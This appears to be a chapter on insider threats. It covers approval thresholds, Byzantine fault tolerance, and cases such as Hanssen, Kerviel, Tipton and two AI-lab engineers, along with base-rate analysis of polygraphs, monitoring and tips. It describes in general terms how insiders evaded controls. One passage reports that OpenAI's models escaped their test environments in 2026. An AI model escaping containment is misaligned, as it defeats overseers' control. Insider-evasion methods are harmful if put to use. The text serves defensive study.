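Thresholds can be very effective if corruption is rare and independent. If each of the ten approvers has a 2% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 18%, and the chance that at least two are is 1.6%. Requiring a third signature appears to reduce the risk to about 0.09%, the chance that at least three are corrupt. But corruption isn't independent if a corrupt approver recruits a friend. A forged document also undermines independence, because an honest approver who believes it will sign just as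 a corrupt one would. The number of required signatures, *k*, therefore has to exceed the number of approvers who are corrupt or deceived. Setting *k* very high creates a different problem, since if nine of the ten must sign, any two can block every request.

Computer scientists have studied the related question of how honest participants can agree when some of the others lie. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), imagine an army camped around a city. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

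Three generals who have only spoken messages cannot guarantee that the loyal ones will act together if one is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant reports that the commander told him to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders. The first lieutenant hears the same words in both cases. Because the commander may be loyal, he has to obey, so he attacks. But if the commander is the traitor, the second lieutenant follows the same reasoning and retreats, and the two loyal officers do opposite things.

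Adding a fourth general solves the problem when there is one traitor, because the three lieutenants can tell each other what they heard and follow the majority. Withstanding *f* traitors takes at least 3*f* + 1 generals, so two traitors require seven generals and three require ten.

Unforgeable signatures remove this limit. Lieutenants can then show each other the signed orders they received, which exposes a commander who signed conflicting ones. The equivalent in a company is a manager who tells the board that the safety team had no objections, and tells the safety team that the board has already decided. A signed record that both groups can read makes that hard to get away with, but the record can still be false. Lamport and colleagues explain that their methods ensure only that everyone uses the same input, so all the loyal generals may agree on the same false report.

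Both the approval threshold and the 3*f* + 1 rule work only if the number of corrupt people stays within a limit, and no procedure can verify that it does. An approver who behaves honestly until the day they choose to cheat has the same record up to then as one who is honest for life. The company could appoint a committee to investigate the approvers, but it would then have to assume a limit on the number of corrupt committee members. Signatures avoid the 3*f* + 1 limit only if they can't be forged, which in an office means that nobody can use a colleague's login.

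Organisations decide by judgement how many insiders to plan for, and many nuclear security systems are designed to withstand only one. In a survey of experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable nuclear material, most considered a single insider a highly credible threat, but none said the same of several working together, according to Bunn and Sagan. About a tenth of the crimes in their database were conspiracies, so the experts seem too confident in discounting them.

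### What if no insider knows everything?

This argument may overstate how much an insider knows. Employees know their own part of an organisation, but much of what they believe about the rest is out of date. Suppose a plan depends on five facts about the controls and the insider is 90% sure of each. If the five are independent, the chance that all five are right is only 59%. The IAEA recommends dividing up areas, duties, working hours and information so that one person is unlikely to have enough access, authority or knowledge to complete a malicious act. An insider who has to step outside normal duties to learn more is also easier to notice.

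The reply is right about most insiders, but an insider who has found one reliable gap doesn't need to understand the rest of the system. Someone willing to go to prison may also accept a 59% chance. Whether ignorance protects the organisation therefore depends on whether a patient employee can learn enough about the system, and three measures make that harder.

Secrecy works best for facts that few people need and that change often, such as which week's access logs an auditor will read. It works badly for fixed arrangements because everyone learns them eventually, and it can stop honest staff from reporting a fault. It also fails if the people keeping the secret gain by revealing it. In 2004 the US Department of Energy's inspector general found that managers of the guard company at Y-12 had told guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings mock attackers would target. The guards were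 rated "outstanding", and the company earned bonuses.

Random selection is stronger because it does not rely on a secret. An employee may know that auditors check one transaction in ten, but not which one. A single false transaction has a 10% chance of being checked, while the chance that at least one of twenty is checked is 88%. Assigning reviewers at random works similarly, provided that the insider can't withdraw a request and resubmit it to get a new reviewer. In the company with two corrupt employees, ten draws raise the chance of being assigned the accomplice from 0.5% to about 5%.

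Staff rotation breaks up friendships and makes old knowledge less useful. The IAEA advises managers to rotate the members of two-person teams whenever possible. A successor may also notice an entry in the files that makes no sense. But a newcomer who can't recognise a wrong act is a poor reviewer, and an insider who moves through several departments learns the weaknesses of each. Rotation helps most when the replacement is competent and the company cancels the old access on the day of the move.

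Someone still has to run the random draw, schedule the rotations and decide which logs the auditors will read, and that person knows what everyone else has to guess. Bunn and Sagan recommend especially strong review and monitoring for the people who know most about how an organisation protects itself against insiders.

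## What do known insider cases show?

Robert Hanssen and Eddie Tipton worked on the protections they defeated. Hanssen hunted Soviet spies for the FBI while selling secrets to Moscow, and Tipton handled computer security for American lotteries while rigging their draws. Jérôme Kerviel, whose hidden bets cost a French bank €4.9 billion, had processed other traders' deals before he became a trader. Linwei Ding and Abdulrahman Alfozan were engineers at AI companies. Courts have convicted all of them except Alfozan, who is awaiting trial.

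### Robert Hanssen at the FBI

Hanssen became an FBI agent in 1976 and spent most of his career in counterintelligence against the Soviet Union and later Russia. He began selling secrets in 1979 and continued until his arrest in February 2001, with two breaks of several years. The US Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the case in 2003.

He learned from his job how the FBI looked for spies. He knew which Soviet officers were secretly helping the United States, and in the late 1980s the bureau assigned him to a study of whether it had a traitor. Later he searched the FBI's computerised case files for his own name and address to find out whether anyone was investigating him.

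The FBI had security clearances, rules that limited secret files to people who needed them, and a database that could record who searched for what. But it applied these controls loosely to its own agents. In 25 years it never gave Hanssen a polygraph, and nobody routinely reviewed the record of searches. From 1995 he worked at a State Department office where neither organisation really supervised him. When he broke into a colleague's computer, he said he was demonstrating a security weakness, and his superiors believed him. His brother-in-law, also an agent, told a supervisor in 1990 that he suspected Hanssen, but the FBI took no action.

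The FBI eventually realised that someone was betraying its operations. Its investigators were convinced the traitor worked for the CIA and pursued an innocent CIA officer for years. They identified Hanssen only after the government paid a former Russian intelligence officer for a file that included a recording of Hanssen's voice. He pleaded guilty, received a life sentence and died in prison in 2023.

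Hanssen betrayed dozens of human sources, at least three of whom were executed, and handed over thousands of pages of secrets, including American plans for nuclear war. He received more than $600,000 in cash and diamonds for this. The inspector general concluded that he escaped detection because of long-standing weaknesses in the FBI's internal security, not because he was exceptionally clever. The case is therefore poor evidence of how well-run controls perform, because unread logs would also have missed a careless spy.

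### Jérôme Kerviel at Société Générale

Kerviel was a junior trader in Paris. His desk was supposed to earn small profits from price differences and balance each trade with an opposite one, so that the bank risked little if the market moved. Before he became a trader in 2005, he spent several years in the departments that support traders and process their deals. He knew which checks followed each kind of entry and roughly how long he had before someone made them.

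The bank separated duties, so traders made deals while other departments recorded them, confirmed them with the other party and measured the risk. But its main limit applied to the net position, or what remained after opposite trades cancelled out. Kerviel entered fictitious trades that seemed to balance his real ones, making an enormous bet look small, and he replaced the false entries before anyone confirmed them.

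The bank's own inquiry in 2008 counted about 75 alerts concerning Kerviel's trades between mid-2006 and January 2008. Staff closed them one after another without uncovering the fraud. In November 2007 the derivatives exchange Eurex wrote to the bank about his trading, and the bank relied on his explanations in its reply. The inquiry found that staff had generally followed their procedures but had not investigated further when his answers were implausible.

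If each of 75 alerts had independently had a 5% chance of prompting a full investigation, the chance that none did would be 0.95^75, or about 2%. Either the real chance was much lower than 5%, or the alerts were not independent. The second explanation fits the inquiry's account. The alerts went to different departments, but each department got its answer from Kerviel, and nobody compared the answers.

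In January 2008 staff questioned an unusually large exposure in the trader's records. This time they contacted the supposed other party, which did not recognise the trades. This check, similar to telephoning an executive to ask whether an email is genuine, exposed the fraud within days, after two years of questioning the trader himself had failed to do so.

By then Kerviel had bet about €50 billion, more than the bank's market value. The bank lost €4.9 billion selling the positions. In 2010 a Paris court sentenced him to five years in prison, two of them suspended. In 2016 an appeal court cut the damages he owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million because the bank's failings had contributed to the loss.

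Kerviel has always maintained that his superiors knew what he was doing and tolerated it while he made money. The courts did not accept this as a defence, although the bank's inquiry criticised his managers' supervision. There was no sign that he took the bank's money for himself. His motives were apparently those of an opportunist, a bonus and a reputation, but he planned and falsified records like a determined insider.

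### Eddie Tipton and the lottery draws

In 2003, Tipton joined the Multi-State Lottery Association, an Iowa-based body that runs games for many American states, and he later became its director of information security. He also wrote software that several states used to pick winning numbers, and he knew how the association tested and installed it.

The draw computers were kept in locked rooms under camera surveillance. An outside laboratory certified the software, and the association's employees were not allowed to play. Tipton had added a few lines to the program that made its numbers predictable on a handful of dates each year. On every other day it worked properly, so testing its results then would have found nothing wrong. Lotteries in other states also relied on the laboratory's approval, so the one alteration it missed affected all of their draws.

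Investigators discovered the scheme through a $16.5 million ticket that Tipton bought at a Des Moines petrol station in December 2010. He could not claim the prize himself. Almost a year later, representatives of an undisclosed owner tried to collect it, but the Iowa Lottery refused to pay without knowing who had bought the ticket. In 2014 investigators released the shop's security video, and people who had worked with Tipton recognised him. Investigators then linked him to earlier prizes in Colorado, Wisconsin, Kansas and Oklahoma, which his brother and friends had helped him collect.

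Tipton pleaded guilty in 2017 and received a sentence of up to 25 years, of which he served about five before his release on parole. The court ordered him to repay about $2.2 million. The prize he failed to collect was several times larger. Tipton knew the rule about identifying winners, but he still needed a real person with a believable story to claim the prize at the counter.

### Linwei Ding at Google

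Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He had access to designs for the chips, networks and software in the data centres where Google trains large AI models. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* summarises the trial evidence. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google Cloud account. In that period he also discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began setting up another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

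Google monitored certain transfers out of its network and recorded employees' badge scans at its doors. The first indictment, from March 2024, alleged that Ding changed the form of the material before uploading it, which helped him avoid immediate detection. It also alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at an American office while Ding was in China, so that he appeared to be at work.

The indictment also described how Google nearly missed the theft. In early December 2023 the company noticed another upload by Ding and questioned him. He said he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Google searched its older records only after learning, later that month, that he had presented himself at an investors' event in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company. It then found the earlier uploads, which had begun about nineteen months before. Google's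 monitoring had detected the December upload, but as at Société Générale, the investigator accepted the suspect's own explanation.

Ding's lawyers argued at trial that the documents were not legally trade secrets and that prosecutors were turning Google's employee rules into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). In January 2026 the jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions, ruling that there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

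On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives the fine as $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. Ding is appealing against his conviction, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

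Restitution is a poor measure of what Google lost, because the value of the designs depends on what a competitor can do with them. Ding's sentence also matters for deterrence, because an engineer tempted to do the same will probably look at what he received rather than the ten-year maximum for each theft count.

The judge also described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", in a ruling quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If that is right, a fairly clumsy insider took thousands of pages from one of the world's most technically capable companies and kept his job for about eight months after the main uploads ended, and a careful one would presumably have been harder to find.

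### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan, who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025, is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. The maximum sentence is five years. The charge has not been proven, and he is presumed innocent.

On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company believes it had been there for about two days. Executives often discussed research, product plans and relations with governments in that room, and Alfozan had no authority to enter it or attend the meetings, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Security cameras had recorded him near the room on several dates before the discovery.

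If the allegations are true, he knew where the most sensitive conversations took place and when he could get in. A rule about who may attend a meeting does not keep people out of the empty room unless a lock or guard enforces it. The cameras could help identify a suspect but could not stop anyone from planting a recorder. OpenAI's restrictions on files did not protect against a microphone, which picks up whatever people say aloud.

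Investigators allegedly found a second device in an unattended bag on 5 October. The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. OpenAI says no model weights, source code or customer data were taken (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*). When the charge became public, nobody gave a motive or alleged that a foreign government had directed him.

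Prosecutors put more emphasis on Alfozan's connections to Saudi Arabia, his home country, when they asked the court to keep him in custody. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing* (2026) reported the claim in its title. Prosecutors also alleged that a Saudi military official had bought the plane tickets on which Alfozan's wife and infant son left the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). At a hearing on 19 October, the magistrate judge, Alex Tse, was troubled by a Saudi consulate's offer to pay Alfozan's entire bail, whatever the amount. He initially kept Alfozan in jail as a flight risk.

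On 24 November Tse changed his mind and allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving Northern California. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered foreign agent. Prosecutors replied that the investigation was not finished. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

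The possible harm is still unclear, and none of the following allegations has been tested at trial. Prosecutors say that Alfozan's own computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI throughout September (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026). If so, the recording started weeks before anyone installed the device that staff found on 30 September, and the quick discovery was less of a success than it first appeared. Prosecutors also say that he photographed confidential files and uploaded files to Dropbox (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026).

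### What ended each case

| Insider | Time from first known act to exposure | What ended it | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanssen | About 21 years | A former Russian officer sold his file | Tip |
| Kerviel | Over 2 years | Staff checked trades with the supposed other party | Procedure |
| Tipton | Nearly 9 years | Former associates recognised him on video | Tip, after a procedure blocked the largest prize |
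| Ding | About 19 months | Google learned of his Chinese company | Outside information, after a technical alert |
| Alfozan (alleged) | Days or weeks | Staff found a recorder | Unclear whether procedure or chance |

No technical control stopped any of these insiders by itself, although network monitoring gave Google an early warning about Ding. Cameras and stored records were more useful afterwards, once investigators knew what to look for.

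The two procedures that worked both depended on something the insider did not control. Société Générale finally asked another company to confirm Kerviel's trades, and the Iowa Lottery insisted on knowing who had bought the ticket, so the insider needed a genuine buyer who could come forward. The checks that failed mostly accepted a document, a test result or an explanation that the insider had prepared.

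### Bunn and Sagan's lessons

Bunn and Sagan's guide presents ten lessons as mistakes to avoid, drawing on cases from nuclear sites, armies, intelligence agencies and other guarded organisations. Several of these mistakes closely match the cases in this section. Bunn and Sagan warn managers against believing that serious insider problems happen only elsewhere, as the FBI did when it looked for its traitor at the CIA. They also warn against expecting background checks to solve the problem. Hanssen began spying about three years after becoming an agent, and Ding began copying files three years after joining Google, so even a perfect check at hiring might have found nothing.

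Another mistake is to assume that colleagues will interpret warning signs correctly. Bunn and Sagan give the example of Bruce Ivins, the US Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters of 2001. Kerviel's 75 alerts illustrate the same mistake. Bunn and Sagan also warn organisations not to assume that staff follow security rules, and the FBI's unread search records show why. They add that insiders know about the protections and can work around them, as Tipton did by choosing only a few dates.

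The warning about conspiracies needs some adjustment here, because none of these insiders is known to have recruited the person who was supposed to review his work. Tipton's helpers collected prizes, and Ding's colleague scanned a badge. A company looking only for corrupt pairs of approvers would have missed both. Ding's colleague may have meant no harm, which fits another lesson, that people can cause serious security failures without malicious intent.

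Bunn and Sagan also advise against relying on a single protective measure, and against focusing so much on prevention that an organisation neglects to limit the damage. The lotteries made the first mistake by relying on one certificate. Iowa's refusal to pay limited the damage years after the software had been compromised, before anyone knew that it had.

These cases give less support to the remaining lesson, that workplace culture and disgruntled employees matter. Hanssen wanted money and excitement, Kerviel wanted recognition, and Tipton and Ding stood to gain financially. The lesson could still be right, because saboteurs are more likely than thieves to act out of resentment, and none of these men was a saboteur.

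The guide's agreement with these cases is also weaker evidence than it looks. Bunn and Sagan chose their examples because protection had failed, so a second collection of failures will naturally resemble theirs. Neither collection includes cases where the same controls worked.

### The insiders nobody hears about

Any list of known cases is missing two groups of insiders. The first group were stopped early or gave up. A company that catches an engineer copying files on the first afternoon may dismiss him quietly to avoid publicity, and someone who looks at the controls and gives up leaves no record. The second group took what they wanted, and their employers still don't know.

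Consider two hypothetical industries, each with 100 determined insiders over ten years.

| Outcome | Industry A | Industry B |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped before doing harm | 80 | 5 |
| Exposed after doing harm | 5 | 5 |
| Never found | 15 | 90 |

If controls stopped 80% of insiders in one industry and only 5% in another, but early stops stayed private, a researcher could still see five similar scandals in each. The details of those scandals would not show which industry had stopped more insiders. Cases like Hanssen's can therefore show how a control fails, but not how often.

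This also means that we can't use the table of how the cases ended to rank the controls. Tips and outside information ended most of these cases, but that may be because procedures stop many other insiders before there is a case to report, or because procedures stop hardly anyone, and we can't tell which from these cases.

The insiders who become known are probably unusual. Kerviel and Tipton repeated their frauds, which gave others more chances to notice, whereas someone who copies one file and does nothing else may never attract attention. Some become known only because they identify themselves, as Edward Snowden did in 2013 after leaking American surveillance documents. Public inquiries and criminal trials are more likely when losses are large and the organisation is willing to involve the police.

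Despite these problems, a single case can disprove a guarantee. A laboratory certified the software that Tipton had altered, so outside certification does not ensure that a program is free of tampering. The case does not show what fraction of altered programs such laboratories detect.

Investigators can estimate how many cases of a common offence remain hidden. Suppose a large company's random audits uncover 12 expense frauds in a year and its anonymous hotline uncovers 10, with 4 frauds found by both. The hotline found a third of the frauds that the audits found (4 of 12). If it also found a third of all frauds, there were about 30. The two methods found 18 different frauds between them, which leaves about 12 undiscovered. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

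The estimate assumes that audits and the hotline detect fraud independently. A fraudster who knows how to avoid the auditors may also know how to avoid giving colleagues a reason to call the hotline, in which case the true number is higher than the estimate. The method can't be used to estimate thefts of model weights, because there are no confirmed public cases to count.

An organisation can instead create its own cases. If it secretly submits 50 false requests and reviewers reject all 50, it can be about 95% confident that they would approve fewer than 6% of similar requests. No cases are missing, because the organisation knows how many attempts there were. But the result applies only to requests like the ones in the test. Newly hired consultants can imitate an opportunist well enough, but they are unlikely to think of a gap that a long-serving accounts clerk has noticed.

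## Can vetting and monitoring find a determined insider?

Besides checking each sensitive act, an organisation can try to identify the person who means harm. Vetting checks people's backgrounds before they receive access, and sometimes again later. Monitoring tracks what they do with that access, mainly through records of downloads, logins and door badges. Either way, the organisation is looking for a handful of people among thousands of honest ones, so most of the people flagged by even a fairly accurate test will be innocent.

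### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The polygraph, or lie detector, illustrates the problem. It records heart rate and other bodily reactions during questioning by an examiner, who then judges from the charts whether the person is lying. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council's review of the evidence on screening employees this way, includes a calculation for an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, ten of whom are spies.

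The review committee assumed an "accuracy index" of 0.90, which is better than research suggests polygraphs can achieve. This means, roughly, that a random spy would look more deceptive than a random loyal employee nine times in ten. The agency still has to choose how suspicious a result must be before a person fails, and the table shows two choices.

| | Test set to catch most spies | Test set to spare the innocent |
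|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |

To catch eight of the ten spies, the agency has to investigate 1,606 people, of whom only about one in 200 is a spy. If it sets the test so that fewer loyal employees fail, 39 of them fail, but eight of the ten spies pass and keep their access.

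There are so many false alarms because there are 999 loyal employees for every spy. If a share *b* of the staff are spies, and a share *s* of spies and a share *f* of everyone else fail the test, the chance that a person who fails is a spy is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*). With *b* at 0.1%, *s* at 80% and *f* at 16%, the result is 0.5%. Statisticians call *b* the base rate. When it is very low, even a small error rate among loyal employees produces more alarms than the spies do.

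Overall accuracy is misleading here. The test that flags few innocent people classifies over 99.5% of people correctly, but a test that passed everyone would be right 99.9% of the time and find no spies.

Real polygraph screening probably performs worse than the example. The committee based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies, in which polygraphs did much better than chance. But all the studies tested people about specific incidents, and many used mock crimes, in which participants had little to lose. Screening asks broader questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed a secret. These are harder to test than "Did you take the file home yesterday?" because an honest person may be unsure what counts. The committee also warned that people can deliberately alter every reaction the machine measures, and serious spies have the most reason to learn how. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed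 two polygraph tests while selling secrets to Moscow.

The National Research Council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on them for screening employees. The tests may still deter some people from applying for sensitive jobs and prompt others to confess, but those effects depend on people believing that the tests work. The Council warned that the same belief could lead managers to relax other precautions.

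### Automated monitoring

The same arithmetic applies to software that monitors staff activity, except that the software repeats the test continually. Suppose a hypothetical AI company has 5,000 employees, two of whom are stealing research, and uses software that flags unusual downloads. In a week when a thief copies files, the software has a 50% chance of flagging that thief. Each week it also wrongly flags 1% of honest employees.

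The company would get about 50 false alarms a week, or 2,600 a year. If each takes three hours to check, that is full-time work for four people. An honest employee would have about a 41% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the weeks were independent. In practice, engineers who move large files as part of their job would probably set off many of the alarms. Analysts might learn to ignore alarms from these engineers, which would make it easier for one of them to steal files unnoticed.

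The company could add a second alert, for people who enter the building at unusual hours, or it could monitor only the 100 employees who can read the model weights. In the table, the second alert is assumed to have the same error rates as the first and to be independent of it.

| What triggers an inquiry | False alarms a year | Chance of flagging an active thief in a given week |
|---|---|---|
| Download alert | About 2,600 | 50% |
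| Either alert | About 5,200 | 75% |
| Both alerts in the same week | About 26 | 25% |
| Download alert, for 100 people only | About 50 | 50% in the group, none outside it |

Requiring both alerts removes 99% of the false alarms but halves the chance of catching a thief. The benefit shrinks if the alerts have a common cause. Before a product launch, for example, honest engineers download more files and work late. If half of those who set off the download alert also set off the other one, the company would have 25 false alarms a week instead of one every two weeks. The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons for combining screening methods but found no serious studies of how well this works.

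An alert is more useful when a better test can check it. Doctors sometimes screen patients with an imprecise test because a more accurate one can check the positive results, but the committee pointed out that the polygraph has no such follow-up. A suspicious download is easier to check, since an investigator can ask the head of the project whether the employee needed the file. Société Générale and Google each lost time by asking the suspect instead.

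Monitoring fewer people produces fewer false alarms and, if the group contains a thief, raises the base rate. One thief among 100 people is much easier to find than two among 5,000. The US Department of Energy cut its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. If all ten spies in the earlier example worked in a group of 2,000, the test set to catch most of them would wrongly fail about 318 people instead of 1,598. One in 41 of those who failed would be a spy, up from one in 200, but that is still far too few to justify dismissing anyone on the result alone.

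A company can narrow its monitoring only if it has already narrowed access. At OpenAI, anyone who could open the main code repository could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work, according to former employees and others cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository does not contain model weights.

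None of these calculations allows for an insider who adapts. A thief who knows about the download alert can copy a few pages a day or photograph a screen. Even activity that leaves a record can look like ordinary work. A court filing alleges that Alfozan used OpenAI's internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers, but an assistant arranging the executives' trip might have asked the tool the same question.

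### What vetting can and cannot see

Vetting works best at finding past events that left a record, such as a conviction, a large debt or a dismissal. In Kelly and Shlegeris's *Control & Computer Security*, a recorded conversation, the retired FBI agent Steve Kelly describes American clearance investigations that can go back to a person's eighteenth birthday and include interviews with neighbours. Private employers mostly do less, though many check criminal records and social media.

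Vetting can also expose a false identity, if the employer confirms that the applicant is the person in the documents. In 2024 the American security-training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a North Korean worker as a software engineer. He had passed a background check and four video interviews using a stolen American identity. The check found nothing wrong because it examined the American's record. The company discovered the problem through monitoring, when its software detected malware on the laptop it had sent him.

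Vetting cannot detect a change of loyalty that happens after the check. Kelly's examples are an employee who runs into money or relationship problems, or who comes to resent the organisation after seeing it from the inside. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) notes that people accused or convicted in several major American espionage and terrorism cases had already passed screening. Repeating the checks every few years helps find new debts and arrests, but investigators have nothing to find if an employee's loyalty has changed in secret.

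The case of Bruce Ivins is harder to classify. He had worked with anthrax at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, for about two decades when someone posted letters containing its spores in autumn 2001. Five people died and 17 fell ill. Investigators asked Ivins to help analyse the spores, and for years they pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom they later cleared. The government paid Hatfill a settlement worth about $5.8 million. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges. The FBI concluded that he had acted alone, but no court tested the evidence, and a National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from.

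If the FBI was right, the army missed warnings it could have found. A panel of behavioural experts who read Ivins's psychiatric records concluded in 2011 that his history should have disqualified him from secret work. But the panel already knew that he was the suspect when it read them. Many scientists have had psychiatric treatment, and hardly any of them attack anyone. Excluding them all would mostly remove harmless people and might discourage others from seeking help.

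The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether everyone who works with the most dangerous pathogens should go through a formal reliability programme like those for nuclear and chemical weapons. Such programmes can include psychological evaluations, polygraphs, drug tests and credit checks. NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) advised against a national programme. The board found very little evidence that the additional assessments could identify people who pose an insider threat. It also feared the assessments would drive talented researchers into other fields, and that isolating the remaining scientists might increase the risk.

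The board argued against the programme partly because laboratories already screened people very effectively, citing how few of their candidates failed the federal security check. But few failures could also mean that both checks look for the same things and miss the same people. The board preferred to strengthen a culture of responsibility, which many of those it consulted considered the best defence. That was their professional opinion, and the board had no measurements showing that either culture or psychological tests stop insiders. Its argument about cost is stronger, because the programme was not cheap and its benefits were unproven.

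### Why tips find more fraud

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 fraud cases that its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of them, internal audits 15% and management reviews 13%. Surveillance and automated transaction monitoring each uncovered at most 5%. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

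Rank and collusion both increase the loss, but in different ways.

| Who committed the fraud | Median loss | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary employee | $50,000 | 8 months |
| Manager | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owner or executive | $475,000 | 23 months |
| One person | $55,000 | 12 months |
| Two people | $125,000 | 12 months |
| Three or more people | $324,000 | 12 months |

Executives' frauds last almost three times as long as those of ordinary employees, perhaps because executives can override controls and subordinates are afraid to question them. Groups take more money than individuals in the same 12 months. Employees with more than ten years' service caused a median loss of $200,000, four times the median for those in their first year. This fits the idea that insiders become more dangerous as they learn the system, although long-serving staff also tend to hold more senior posts.

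Tips lead other detection methods, probably because colleagues, customers and suppliers notice things that nobody designed an alert for. A clerk may know that a supplier's address is an empty shop. Customers and suppliers also have their own records, which the fraudster cannot alter. About 55% of the tips came from employees, 21% from customers and 11% from suppliers.

In these figures, surveillance has the advantage of uncovering frauds sooner, typically after six months, compared with 12 months for tips. This may be partly because it catches simpler frauds, such as stealing from a till.

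Managers who look for warning signs themselves may suspect far more honest employees than fraudsters. ACFE found that 84% of fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural red flag, such as living beyond their means, but that figure covers only people who committed fraud. If 50 of a company's 5,000 employees were fraudsters and 20% of the honest ones showed a red flag, 42 fraudsters and 990 honest people would attract suspicion. A tip, by contrast, usually concerns a particular act that an investigator can check.

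Tips may be less effective against spies than these figures suggest. A fraud leaves a customer or supplier short of money, and eventually someone complains. A company that loses a copy of a file still has the file, so no customer notices anything missing. Tips about espionage have to come from people who know the spy or from the other side, as in the Hanssen case.

An organisation that wants tips has to make reporting safe. Among people who reported a fraud without using a formal channel, 32% went first to their direct supervisor. This is risky if the supervisor is involved, and managers, executives and owners committed more than half of the frauds in the study. Organisations with a hotline or similar channel had a median loss of $100,000 and detected fraud in 11 months, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. Hotlines may not explain the difference, because better-run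 organisations may be more likely to have them. Still, a hotline lets employees report fraud without going through their manager. In the study, 14% of tips were anonymous.

A tip also has to reach someone who will act on it, and people who see one warning ignored have less reason to give another. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) that two OpenAI employees warned executives about weak security months before the company's models escaped their test environments in 2026, and that the executives pressed on to meet release dates.

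Policing leaks can also discourage staff from reporting dangers. *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes how OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling confidential information. Whatever the facts of that dispute, the records that identify someone selling secrets can also identify someone reporting a danger. A company that wants both security and reports needs to tell staff in advance whom they may report to and what they may disclose. Complaints about the company's leaders need a separate channel that those leaders don't control.

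### What AI companies do now

AI developers have started to borrow people and practices from intelligence agencies. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with tents and turnstiles, according to a Financial Times investigation relayed in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

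Anthropic has recruited people from the intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs monitoring its own staff, and it says it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. Before its shares began trading in November 2026, it told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that states and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. Vetting can catch applicants with false identities, but only monitoring or a colleague's report is likely to reveal an employee who was honest when hired and later gives in to threats.

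Kelly recommends keeping the team that looks for insiders somewhat separate from the security department, much as a company separates its auditors from the people they audit. In government, this team is small, has access to data from across the organisation, and assumes from the start that an insider is already there. Former intelligence officers know how patiently a foreign service recruits a source, but that experience does not guarantee success, since their old employers missed Hanssen and Ames for years.

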